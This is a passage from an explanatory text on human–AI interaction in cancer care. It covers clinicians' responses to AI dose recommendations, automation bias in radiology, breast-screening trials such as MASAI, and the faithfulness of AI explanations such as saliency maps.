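Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied what clinicians do with these recommendations in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*. Physicians and trainees from two American cancer centres chose doses for past patients, with no effect on anyone's care. Nine evaluators each evaluated eight lung cancer cases and eight evaluators each evaluated nine liver cancer cases, giving 72 evaluations for each cancer. At least one person evaluated both cancers.

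In the unassisted phase, the evaluator saw the patient's details, scans and treatment plan, entered a dose per session, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. They could not go back once they moved on.

The assisted phase followed immediately for the same patient. The evaluator saw the recommended dose, a chart of predicted TCP and NTCP across the range of possible doses, and plots comparing the patient with others. They entered a dose again, without seeing their earlier answer, and rated how much they trusted the recommendation. Because they had formed their own judgement first, the process resembled an independent check followed by a review. Clinicians who saw the recommendation from the start might anchor on it more strongly.

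The study measures influence by comparing two differences. The initial gap is the AI's dose minus the clinician's first dose, and the change is the clinician's second dose minus the first. Here is an invented lung patient for whom ARCliDS recommends 3.0 Gy per session:

| Clinician | First dose | Second dose | Initial gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 Gy | 2.6 Gy | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| B | 2.7 Gy | 2.8 Gy | +0.3 | +0.1 |
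| C | 3.4 Gy | 3.2 Gy | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| D | 2.0 Gy | 2.0 Gy | +1.0 | 0 |

Clinicians A, B and C all moved towards the recommendation. A started farthest from it and moved the most, a change that would add 6 Gy over the ten remaining sessions. Clinician D ignored the recommendation. If a fifth clinician had started at 3.0 Gy and stayed there, the study could not have shown whether the AI had any influence on that clinician.

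#### What changed

The evaluators changed 41 of the 72 lung decisions (57%) and 34 of the 72 liver decisions (47%). Some raised the dose and others lowered it, so most comparisons of average doses showed no significant difference. Someone who looked only at the averages could have concluded that the AI had no effect.

Changes tended to be larger when the initial gap was larger. The rank correlation between the two was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always rise together. Very few changes went against the AI's advice.

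Part of this correlation could arise without any AI influence, because the clinician's first dose is used to calculate both differences. A clinician who wavers between 2.0 and 2.4 Gy and happens to enter 2.0 first is further from a recommendation of 3.0 Gy, and is also more likely to enter a higher dose the second time. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without AI, so it cannot separate this effect from real influence. However, evaluators probably remembered most of their first answers, and several wrote that they had changed the dose because of the AI's recommendation or predictions.

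Two of the nine lung evaluators never changed a dose. One commented that major trials had shown no benefit from raising the dose, so it was hard to have confidence in the recommendations. The same evaluator was willing to follow the liver version, in one case lowering the dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy when the AI recommended 4.2 Gy. The other gave every lung recommendation the highest trust rating but followed none of them, which suggests that clinicians' stated trust in an AI is a poor measure of whether they rely on it.

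In written comments, some evaluators questioned the model's predictions. They were concerned that the predicted risk of complications barely rose for lung patients even when the dose increased a lot, and that it rose too steeply for liver patients. Although they could not verify the recommended dose, they could ask whether the model's predictions fit what they expected from radiation biology.

#### Does closer agreement mean better decisions?

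After seeing the recommendations, evaluators agreed more with one another. Niraula and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when clinicians give the same patient nearly the same dose and 0 when their doses for one patient vary as much as doses for different patients. For a single evaluator, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.20 in lung cancer and from 0.12 to 0.20 in liver cancer. The uncertainty was large, and agreement was still poor.

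There is a reasonable case for welcoming even this convergence. If eight clinicians choose widely different doses for one patient, most of them must be some distance from the best dose, and a tool that contains useful information should bring the outliers closer to the rest. But clinicians who follow a bad recommendation will also choose more similar doses.

Suppose three clinicians choose 2.0, 2.6 and 3.2 Gy per session, then choose 2.6, 3.0 and 3.2 Gy after seeing a recommendation of 3.4 Gy. The range of their choices halves from 1.2 to 0.6 Gy. Their average error falls from 0.60 to 0.27 Gy if the best dose is 3.2 Gy, but rises from 0.47 to 0.53 Gy if the best dose is 2.4 Gy. Agreement increases by the same amount in both cases, so measuring it cannot show whether the choices became more accurate. In the Iranian contouring study, comparison with a reference contour showed that closer agreement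 had come with lower accuracy, but there is no equivalent reference for a dose.

Niraula and colleagues tried to get around this by scoring the doses before and after with TCP × (1 − NTCP). Among the changed lung decisions, the average score rose by 0.0011, while the median fell by the same amount. The liver scores rose by 0.0059 on average. These differences are tiny, and the test is circular because the predictions came from ARCliDS itself. ARCliDS recommends doses that it scores highly, so clinicians who move towards its recommendation should usually score better, whether or not their patients would benefit.

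About three quarters of the lung changes raised the dose, which is a further reason for caution. If the sceptical evaluator was right about the trials, the AI was influencing the evaluator's colleagues to adopt a policy that had already failed. However, trials of higher doses for patients in general do not rule out a benefit for carefully selected patients.

About three quarters of the liver changes lowered the dose. The tumour had stayed under control in 95 of the 99 liver patients in the original data, so the software had few failures to learn from. It predicted a high chance of control at almost any dose, which made a lower dose look nearly free of risk. One evaluator suggested leaving out the last two sessions because the predicted control hardly changed. That reasoning is sound if the prediction is right, but no one could tell from the data how low the dose can safely go.

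The study found no sign that evaluators relied too much on the AI, but it did not test this with recommendations known to be wrong. The patients also came from ARCliDS's training data, so its predictions were probably better than they would be for new patients. Niraula and colleagues expect clinicians to be more cautious in real care, and the Toronto results give this some support.

They call for a randomised trial to establish whether the tool helps patients. Clinicians would see its recommendation when choosing doses for only one of two groups, and researchers would compare tumour control and side effects years later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in tumour control from 60% to 70%, the trial would need about 350 patients in each group, roughly five times the 67 lung patients whose full data went into ARCliDS.

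## Reading medical images together with AI

No trial has yet shown whether AI dose recommendations help patients. AI has been tested further in breast screening, where a Swedish trial randomised more than 100,000 women and found AI-supported reading no worse than reading by two radiologists, and better on some measures. But in laboratory experiments, radiologists often followed wrong AI suggestions. The results differ partly because the studies combined the reader and the software in different ways.

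### Five ways to combine reader and software

| Arrangement | How it works | What people still have to catch |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown first | The reader sees the software's marks or suggested category before or while examining the image | False marks, and disease the software left unmarked |
| AI shown after an independent reading | The reader records an opinion, then sees the output and may revise it | The same errors, but with an opinion of their own to compare |
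| AI as second reader | Software replaces one of two readers, and people arbitrate disagreements | The first reader has to find disease unaided, and the arbitrators have to decide which opinion is right |
| AI sorts cases by risk | A score decides whether one or two people read the examination | The only reader of a low-scoring case has to catch whatever the score underrated |
| AI clears normal cases alone | Nobody reads low-scoring examinations | Nothing in the cleared cases, because no one sees them |

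When readers see the software's output first, the hardest error to catch is probably disease it left unmarked, because nothing on the screen points to it. A false mark at least shows them a spot to examine.

Reading the image before seeing the AI output protects the reader's own judgement but saves no time, because the reader has already done a full reading. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with ten radiology residents in Romania. The residents rated 223 breasts unaided, and four weeks later they saw their own ratings again with the AI output. They changed the BI-RADS category in 9.7% of readings, 125 times upwards and 91 times downwards. They also recognised 82.3% of the breasts that two experts had placed in category 4 or higher, up from 72.0% unaided. As in the ARCliDS dose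 study, nobody took a second look without AI, so a second look alone may explain some of the changes.

### Wrong suggestions in the laboratory

In the best-known experiment on automation bias in mammography, radiologists saw the suggested answer from the start. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

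| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the mammograms that the AI had labelled incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that set the category too high. In clinical practice, a step up from category 3 to category 4 would mean a biopsy.

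These figures compare ratings made with right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms unaided. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, since a radiologist who chose category 2 when the answer was 1 would still have sent the woman back to routine screening. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that errors were planted at a far higher rate than they occur in clinical systems.

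#### How much the error rate matters

The very experienced radiologists' figures can be used to estimate their overall accuracy at different error rates:

Expected accuracy = (share of suggestions that are right × 82.3%) + (share that are wrong × 45.5%)

If 30% of suggestions are wrong, as in the experiment, the weighted average is 0.70 × 82.3 + 0.30 × 45.5, or about 71%. If 2% are wrong, it is 0.98 × 82.3 + 0.02 × 45.5, or about 82%.

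The example assumes that wrong suggestions fall on mammograms of the same difficulty and that radiologists resist them equally well however rare they are. The second assumption is doubtful, because people who rarely see the software fail will probably trust it more. But this makes little difference to the radiologists' average accuracy. Even if they got every wrongly labelled mammogram wrong, their accuracy at a 2% error rate would still be nearly 81%.

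More seriously, the calculation counts every error equally. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so a 2% error rate could in principle mean missing every cancer. Readers could be right about 82% of mammograms and still miss most of the cancers.

#### Cancers the software missed

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. For the 14 cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% unaided and 39% with the software.

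Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked slightly less closely at these cases when they had the software. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. These differences may be too small to explain the whole drop in sensitivity.

The readers handled false marks much better. On normal mammograms that the software had marked, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with AI. In one such case, six of the ten readers recalled the woman when reading without AI, but only two did after seeing three AI marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. The study was small and deliberately filled with difficult cases, but it suggests that leaving a cancer unmarked can do more harm than marking healthy tissue.

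#### False marks on brain scans

False marks from AI software misled some readers in a study of brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists in Munich read 20 scans of brain arteries twice, with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they had to look at its marks before the original images. Half of the scans had at least one false mark, often on a harmless loop of artery.

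The three inexperienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spot was not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with AI. With AI, they also recommended follow-up scans 21 times instead of 9. The three moderately experienced readers changed less, from 18 certain ratings to 14, and the difference could be due to chance. The three very experienced readers gave 19 certain ratings both times.

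With only three readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect on the experts. Still, their result differs from that of the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, possibly because a mark on an artery is easier to check than a suggested BI-RADS category. A neuroradiologist can follow the vessel from slice to slice and see that it forms a loop, whereas a category is a conclusion about the whole image.

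The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. They read faster with it and found every aneurysm, compared with 69% without it. The same readers can therefore show both automation bias and better detection. Two radiologists in the study said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark from the software even if they did not believe it, because they feared legal consequences.

### The final results of MASAI

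MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested AI in real screening. AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* describes the plan. Software would score each examination from 1 to 10 and mark suspicious findings, and only examinations with a score of 10 would get a second reader. Radiologists would recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

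*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading without AI. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

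| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also reduced reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A 44% reduction from two readings per woman would leave an average of about 1.12, which implies that roughly one woman in eight still had two readers.

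Lund University titled its announcement "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is a little stronger than the interval cancer result allows. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not unacceptably worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers.

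The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, which for the AI group is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, and it tested one AI system in one country.

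Results from routine care also support this. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's capital region cut reading work by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, and found one more cancer per 1,000 women.

### How bias and benefit can both hold

Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when AI advice is wrong. The MASAI trial measured the overall effect of using software that was sometimes wrong but often helpful, with two radiologists reading the riskiest cases. That overall effect can be good even if radiologists handle the software's errors badly.

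Suppose that 80 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and that the software marks 64 of these cancers and misses 16. If the Nottingham figures applied, a reader would find about 11 of the 16 alone but only about 6 with the software. Automation bias would therefore cause the reader to miss about five more cancers. The software would still be worth using if it helped the reader find more than five extra cancers among the 64 it marked.

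MASAI therefore does not show that its radiologists were free of automation bias. Some of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group may have been visible on a mammogram that a radiologist passed quickly because the software had marked nothing. The trial counted such cancers, but its results cannot show why the radiologist missed them. If bias caused some of these misses, training or a better display could improve on the trial's results.

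The laboratory findings matter more when the software's error rate rises, for example after a hospital changes its X-ray equipment. Radiologists who have learned to trust the software would then receive far more incorrect advice without knowing it.

### Cancers that arbitrators dismissed

Readers can also trust AI too little, which matters most when arbitrators have to decide about women whom only the software flagged.

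#### Consensus in ScreenTrustCAD

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, studied these decisions in clinical practice. Two radiologists and an AI system each assessed mammograms from nearly 55,000 women. If any of them flagged a mammogram, radiologists held a consensus discussion about whether to recall the woman. In the trial's main result, reported by Karolinska Institutet (2023), one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

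AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the consensus decisions according to who had flagged the woman.

| Flagged by | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

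After discussion, the radiologists recalled 142 of every 1,000 women flagged only by one radiologist and found about 5 cancers. Of every 1,000 flagged only by the AI, they recalled 46 and found about 10 cancers. The radiologists were much more willing to act on a colleague's flag than on the AI's, although the AI's flags led to more cancers being found.

This doesn't prove that they dismissed many cancers. If a group recalls only the women with the most convincing AI flags, a high share of those women will have cancer even if none of the other flagged women do. Researchers have to follow the women who were not recalled to find out how many had cancer.

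#### Ninety-three overruled cancers

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Because the mammograms were old, the women had already been followed for 39 months, and the team knew who had developed cancer. They kept the first reader's original decision and replaced the second reader with Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the resulting cases and, for comparison, those from the original reading by two humans.

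After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The sensitivity figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later, many of which no reader could have been expected to find.

Arbitration removed much of the software's advantage on those later cancers. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that would appear between screening rounds, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between rounds, and 52 were found at the next round.

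Xi and Golden (2026) write in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a post on Google's research blog, that arbitrators "mistakenly overruled" the software in these cases. The decisions were mistaken in hindsight, but many were reasonable. The researchers knew the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the software had not marked the right place. An arbitrator who saw a box around healthy tissue had good reason to dismiss it.

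The arbitrators also correctly overruled the software for 2,307 women without cancer. If they had recalled everyone the software flagged, they would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each of the 93 cancers. The pathway with AI and arbitration recalled about four healthy women for each cancer it found.

Earlier mammograms may also have influenced the arbitrators. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with AI. A finding that looks the same as it did three years ago is usually harmless, and the software did not compare old and new images. It is unclear whether adding this comparison would make the software more accurate. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study in which access to earlier images made no significant difference. The comparison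 might still make the software's suggestions easier to believe.

Warren and colleagues hope that better explanations would help arbitrators recognise correct flags. They also suggest showing a confidence value for each marked area, which the software did not display. Other researchers have directly tested whether better explanations help in this way.

Arbitration also uses up some of the time that AI saves. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which already arbitrated every recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the total time saved would be 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

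#### Looking again after double reading

De Vries and colleagues tested a more cautious arrangement in routine screening in Aberdeen. Two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI output. If they cleared a woman but the software flagged her for recall, readers looked at her case again. This happened with 1,345 of the 10,889 women. The readers recalled 55 of those 1,345 and found 11 cancers that routine screening had missed.

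Nearly two thirds of these extra reviews took 30 seconds or less. That could mean the false flags were easy to dismiss or that the readers were hasty. In just over half of the dismissed cases, readers cited no noticeable change since the last mammogram. The women's three-year follow-up is not complete, so nobody yet knows how many cancers are among the 1,290 dismissed flags.

Showing AI output only after the readers have finished is very unlikely to make them miss a cancer. But it added to their work, requiring about 122 extra reviews for each additional cancer found.

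#### Telling the second reader that the first was AI

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if a human or an AI system makes the first reading. Four radiologists in France read mammograms from 220 women after seeing marks from either a colleague or an AI system. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the researchers told them the source of the marks.

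Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from AI rather than a human. Telling them whether AI or a human had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. They also dismissed 13 correct AI marks. Although second readers corrected AI errors more often, overall accuracy was still lower after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), mainly because the software raised more false alarms.

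### Which radiologists gain from AI

The aneurysm study suggests that inexperienced readers have the most to gain and lose from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, also found that less experienced readers of fracture images generally improved the most. A hospital might conclude that only junior staff should use AI.

The largest study of individual differences doesn't support such a rule. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from a reference value on a scale of 0 to 100.

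AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less so. The average error fell by 0.47 points in the half who benefited most and rose by 0.36 points in the other half. The differences were larger when radiologists judged whether the X-ray was abnormal at all, with individual effects ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. Radiologists who did worse without AI did not reliably gain more from it. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more, and wrong predictions generally made radiologists less accurate.

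Yu and colleagues also show how researchers can wrongly conclude that weaker readers gain the most from AI. A radiologist who has bad luck on some X-rays will probably do better on them the next time, with or without AI. If researchers measure both skill and improvement on the same X-rays, this looks like a benefit of AI for weaker readers. Yu's team found a strong link between skill and improvement when they measured both this way, but the link was no longer significant when they used a separate set of X-rays for each.

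A 2026 meta-analysis of lung nodule detection, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that sensitivity rose with AI assistance by 17.4 percentage points for junior readers and 11 for senior ones. These figures call for caution because the senior figure came from a single study and the studies defined junior readers differently.

Inexperienced readers may well gain more from AI on average in some tasks. But to know whether AI helps a particular radiologist, a department has to test that person with and without it.

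Evidence from routine care suggests that AI can narrow the gap between general radiologists and specialists. In July, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that general radiologists recalled 10.4% of women when using an AI workflow, compared with 9.06% without it. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 3.38% to 3.89%, which was similar to the specialists' share. For every 1,000 women, these figures imply about one more cancer found and 12 more healthy women recalled.

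### Readings without a human

In April 2026, the chief executive of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI" if regulations allowed it. According to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), the chief executive expected major savings and said AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancer.

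There is good evidence that AI can outperform a single reader at detecting cancer on mammograms. Xi and Golden report that Google's software, tested on past mammograms from about 116,000 British women, flagged 9.33 cancers per 1,000, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, with no loss of specificity. It also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that double reading had missed.

But a radiologist also has to avoid recalling healthy women. Among women without cancer in the study by Warren and colleagues, the software marked something on 7% of mammograms, but only 3.2% of the women would have been recalled after arbitration. If the software alone had decided on recalls, needless recalls would have more than doubled. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) likewise reported that if doctors acted on another AI system's intermediate and high risk ratings, they would recall significantly more women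 than radiologists did.

#### Clearing only the normal cases

A more modest proposal is to let AI clear the examinations it classifies as low-risk and have people read the rest. In the Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss, this would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Using one reader per woman instead of two would reduce reading by only half, so a 70% reduction means that many examinations would have no human reader.

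Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women and finds 600 cancers by double reading. Letting software clear low-risk cases would save 140,000 readings and miss about 16 of those cancers. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues. Radiologists there could use the time to assess recalled women or read other scans, which might prevent more harm than reading low-risk mammograms. People who read thousands of normal mammograms may also become less attentive and add little to the software's assessment.

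Sánchez describes a precedent from ophthalmology, a trial of software that checks people with diabetes for retinal damage without a specialist reviewing the images. Among 900 patients, the software met the FDA's targets but missed about one affected patient in eight (a sensitivity of 87.2%).

The MASAI trial cannot settle this question, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Some of its benefit may have come from radiologists finding cancers that the software had rated low-risk. Humans and software miss different cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the 2026 study of Google's software that Xi and Golden summarise, found 40 cancers that two human readers had detected but one reader with AI had not. The researchers classed 35 of them as high-risk.

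The case for removing a reader is also weaker in the United States. Wendie Berg, a breast radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging in February 2026 that MASAI showed an excellent use of AI: replacing one of the two human readers in Europe. In American screening, it is common for only one radiologist to read each mammogram, so replacing that radiologist would leave no human reader.

De Vries and colleagues simulated a compromise in which one person reads every mammogram and the software replaces the second reader only if it and the first reader both see no reason for recall. In their Aberdeen data, this would have reduced reading work by 37% without missing any of the cancers that routine screening had found. This saves less work than the Norwegian proposal, but a person would still read every woman's mammogram.

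#### Noticing when the software gets worse

The software's performance can change, and a human reader who keeps finding cancers in examinations the AI scored low can warn the department that something is wrong. When Google ran its system alongside live screening in London, the new images differed from the older ones used to set it up, and the team had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case. In Aberdeen, the screening service paused changes to its mammography machines during the study because earlier work had shown that such changes might affect the AI.

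If nobody reads the cleared examinations, missed cancers are found only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening, which in Britain is three years later. A programme could have radiologists read a random sample of cleared mammograms, but the sample would have to be very large. In the example above, if the 140,000 saved readings came from 70,000 women whose mammograms nobody read, about one in 4,400 of these women would have a cancer that double reading would have found. Radiologists would have to read about 44,000 cleared mammograms to find ten such cancers.

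## What an explanation of an AI output can and cannot show

The London arbitrators who overruled Google's software could see where it had placed its boxes but not why. An explanation is information offered with an AI output to show why the system gave it. Trials can measure whether clinicians make better decisions with explanations. Researchers don't need clinicians to test whether an explanation is true, and many explanations of medical AI do badly on such tests.

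### What an explanation is not

Suppose software gives a mammogram a score of 80 out of 100. The radiologist may get several kinds of information with the score, but only the last kind in this table is an explanation.

| Information | What it tells the radiologist | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How strongly the software favours "cancer" | Why, and whether the score deserves trust |
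| Uncertainty estimate | How reliable the score is likely to be for this mammogram | Why the software gave it |
| Average accuracy | How often the software is right across many women | Whether this is one of its errors |
| Documentation of training data | Which women and X-ray machines the software learned from | What it used in this image |
| Explanation | What drove the score | Whether the score is right |

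Confidence and uncertainty are easy to confuse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, describes one way to estimate uncertainty, which is to train several networks separately and compare their answers. If five networks score a mammogram 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, the average is 80. Scores of 45, 61, 97, 98 and 99 have the same average, but they are so spread out that the image probably deserves a closer look. Even when the networks agree, they can all be making the same mistake.

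### How the main kinds work

#### Saliency maps

The most common explanation in radiology is the saliency map, a coloured overlay showing the image regions that a method scores as most influential for the output. The simplest version uses the gradient:

Saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the network's score for cancer and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. The formula gives the rate at which the score changes when that one pixel's brightness changes slightly.

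An invented network gives a three-pixel image the score f = 3x₁ + x₁x₂, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the pixels' brightnesses, here 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The gradient for the first pixel is 3 + x₂, or 3.2. For the second it is x₁, or 0.5, and for the third it is 0. A map of these gradients would therefore colour the first pixel strongly, the second faintly and the third not at all, although the third is the brightest.

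Gradients can mislead when a score has levelled off. Suppose a network's score equals the brightness of one pixel, up to a maximum of 0.5. If the pixel's brightness is 0.9, a small change in it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though that pixel produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by gradually brightening a black image into the real one and averaging the gradient along the way. Here the gradient is 1 for the first five ninths of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 5/9. Multiplying this by the pixel's brightness of 0.9 gives 0.5, the full score.

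Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method, uses the last stage of the network that still has a spatial layout. That stage consists of many small grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the score depends on it and adds the grids together. The resulting map is coarse. In Jaheen (2026), *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, each cell covered about 6 mm of breast. Jaheen also used occlusion, which needs no gradients. A program blurred a 12.5 mm window of the mammogram, recorded how far the score fell, then moved the window 6 mm and repeated this across the image.

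#### Feature weights

Feature weights suit software that works from a list of facts, as ARCliDS does when it recommends a dose. SHAP, a method based on game theory, gives each fact a share of the prediction by averaging its effect over every order in which the facts could enter the model.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of lung damage with no facts entered, 16% with tumour size alone, 14% with lung function alone and 26% with both. Tumour size adds 6 percentage points if entered first and 12 if entered second, so its share is the average, 9. Lung function adds 4 or 10, so its share is 7. The two shares add up to the full rise of 16 points. They describe the model, not the disease, so a fact that merely accompanies the real cause can have a large share.

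#### Similar cases and "what if" images

Software can also convert a new image into a list of numbers, find the stored images with the closest numbers and display them with their diagnoses. Radiologists find this natural because they compare findings with cases they remember. But if the software looks up the examples after the network has made its prediction, the examples may have had nothing to do with that prediction. Prototype models avoid this problem by basing the prediction itself on similarity to examples. The Toronto planning software worked in roughly this way, inferring a plan from the most similar earlier patients.

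A "what if" image, or counterfactual, is a version of the patient's image altered so that the AI gives a different output. For example, a program might gradually smooth the edge of a breast mass until the result changed from high to low risk. This suggests that the edge affected the result, provided the program changed nothing else. Other alterations might also have changed the result, but the reader sees only one.

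Researchers can also test whether a network responds to a concept that radiologists already use, such as a nodule's spiky edges. They collect images of spiky-edged and smooth-edged nodules, find the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups, and check whether a shift in that direction raises the cancer score.

#### Written reasoning

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They generate their reasoning a fragment of a word at a time, and each fragment depends on the image, the question and the text so far. Reasoning that comes before the answer becomes part of the input, so it can influence the answer, though it may not. Reasoning that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it.

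### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect, but it is faithful only if it shows what drove the output. Some networks that appeared to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had instead learned to recognise the drain that doctors insert to treat it. For one of these networks, an explanatory map that highlighted the drain would be faithful, although it would look absurd. If the map highlighted the collapsed lung, it would be wrong but convincing, and a radiologist could not tell it from a faithful one by looking.

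The best-known test of faithfulness replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and redraws the map. The randomised network has lost everything it learned about disease, so the map should change completely. If it still traces the ribs and the heart, it was showing edges in the image. A companion test retrains the network on shuffled diagnoses. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), passing both tests is the minimum, because a method can pass them and still be of no practical use.

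Deletion tests are more demanding. A program removes the regions the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and tracks the network's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. An insertion test starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked regions first, which should make confidence rise quickly.

Many studies do an easier check, which is whether the hottest point of the map falls on a lesion that a radiologist has outlined. This mainly tests plausibility. It is weak evidence of faithfulness unless researchers have separately established that the network used the lesion.

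### What the tests found on medical images

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation tests and found that several popular methods produced similar maps before and after the network was scrambled. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun and colleagues, 2021) applied the test to chest X-rays, and also checked whether maps found the disease and whether retrained networks gave consistent maps. All eight methods failed at least one test. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at locating disease. All seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, and its gap to the radiologists was widest on small or irregularly shaped abnormalities.

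*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* cites a survey of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 offered explanations, and only one of those formally measured the quality of its explanations.

#### Maps that are faithful but miss the cancer

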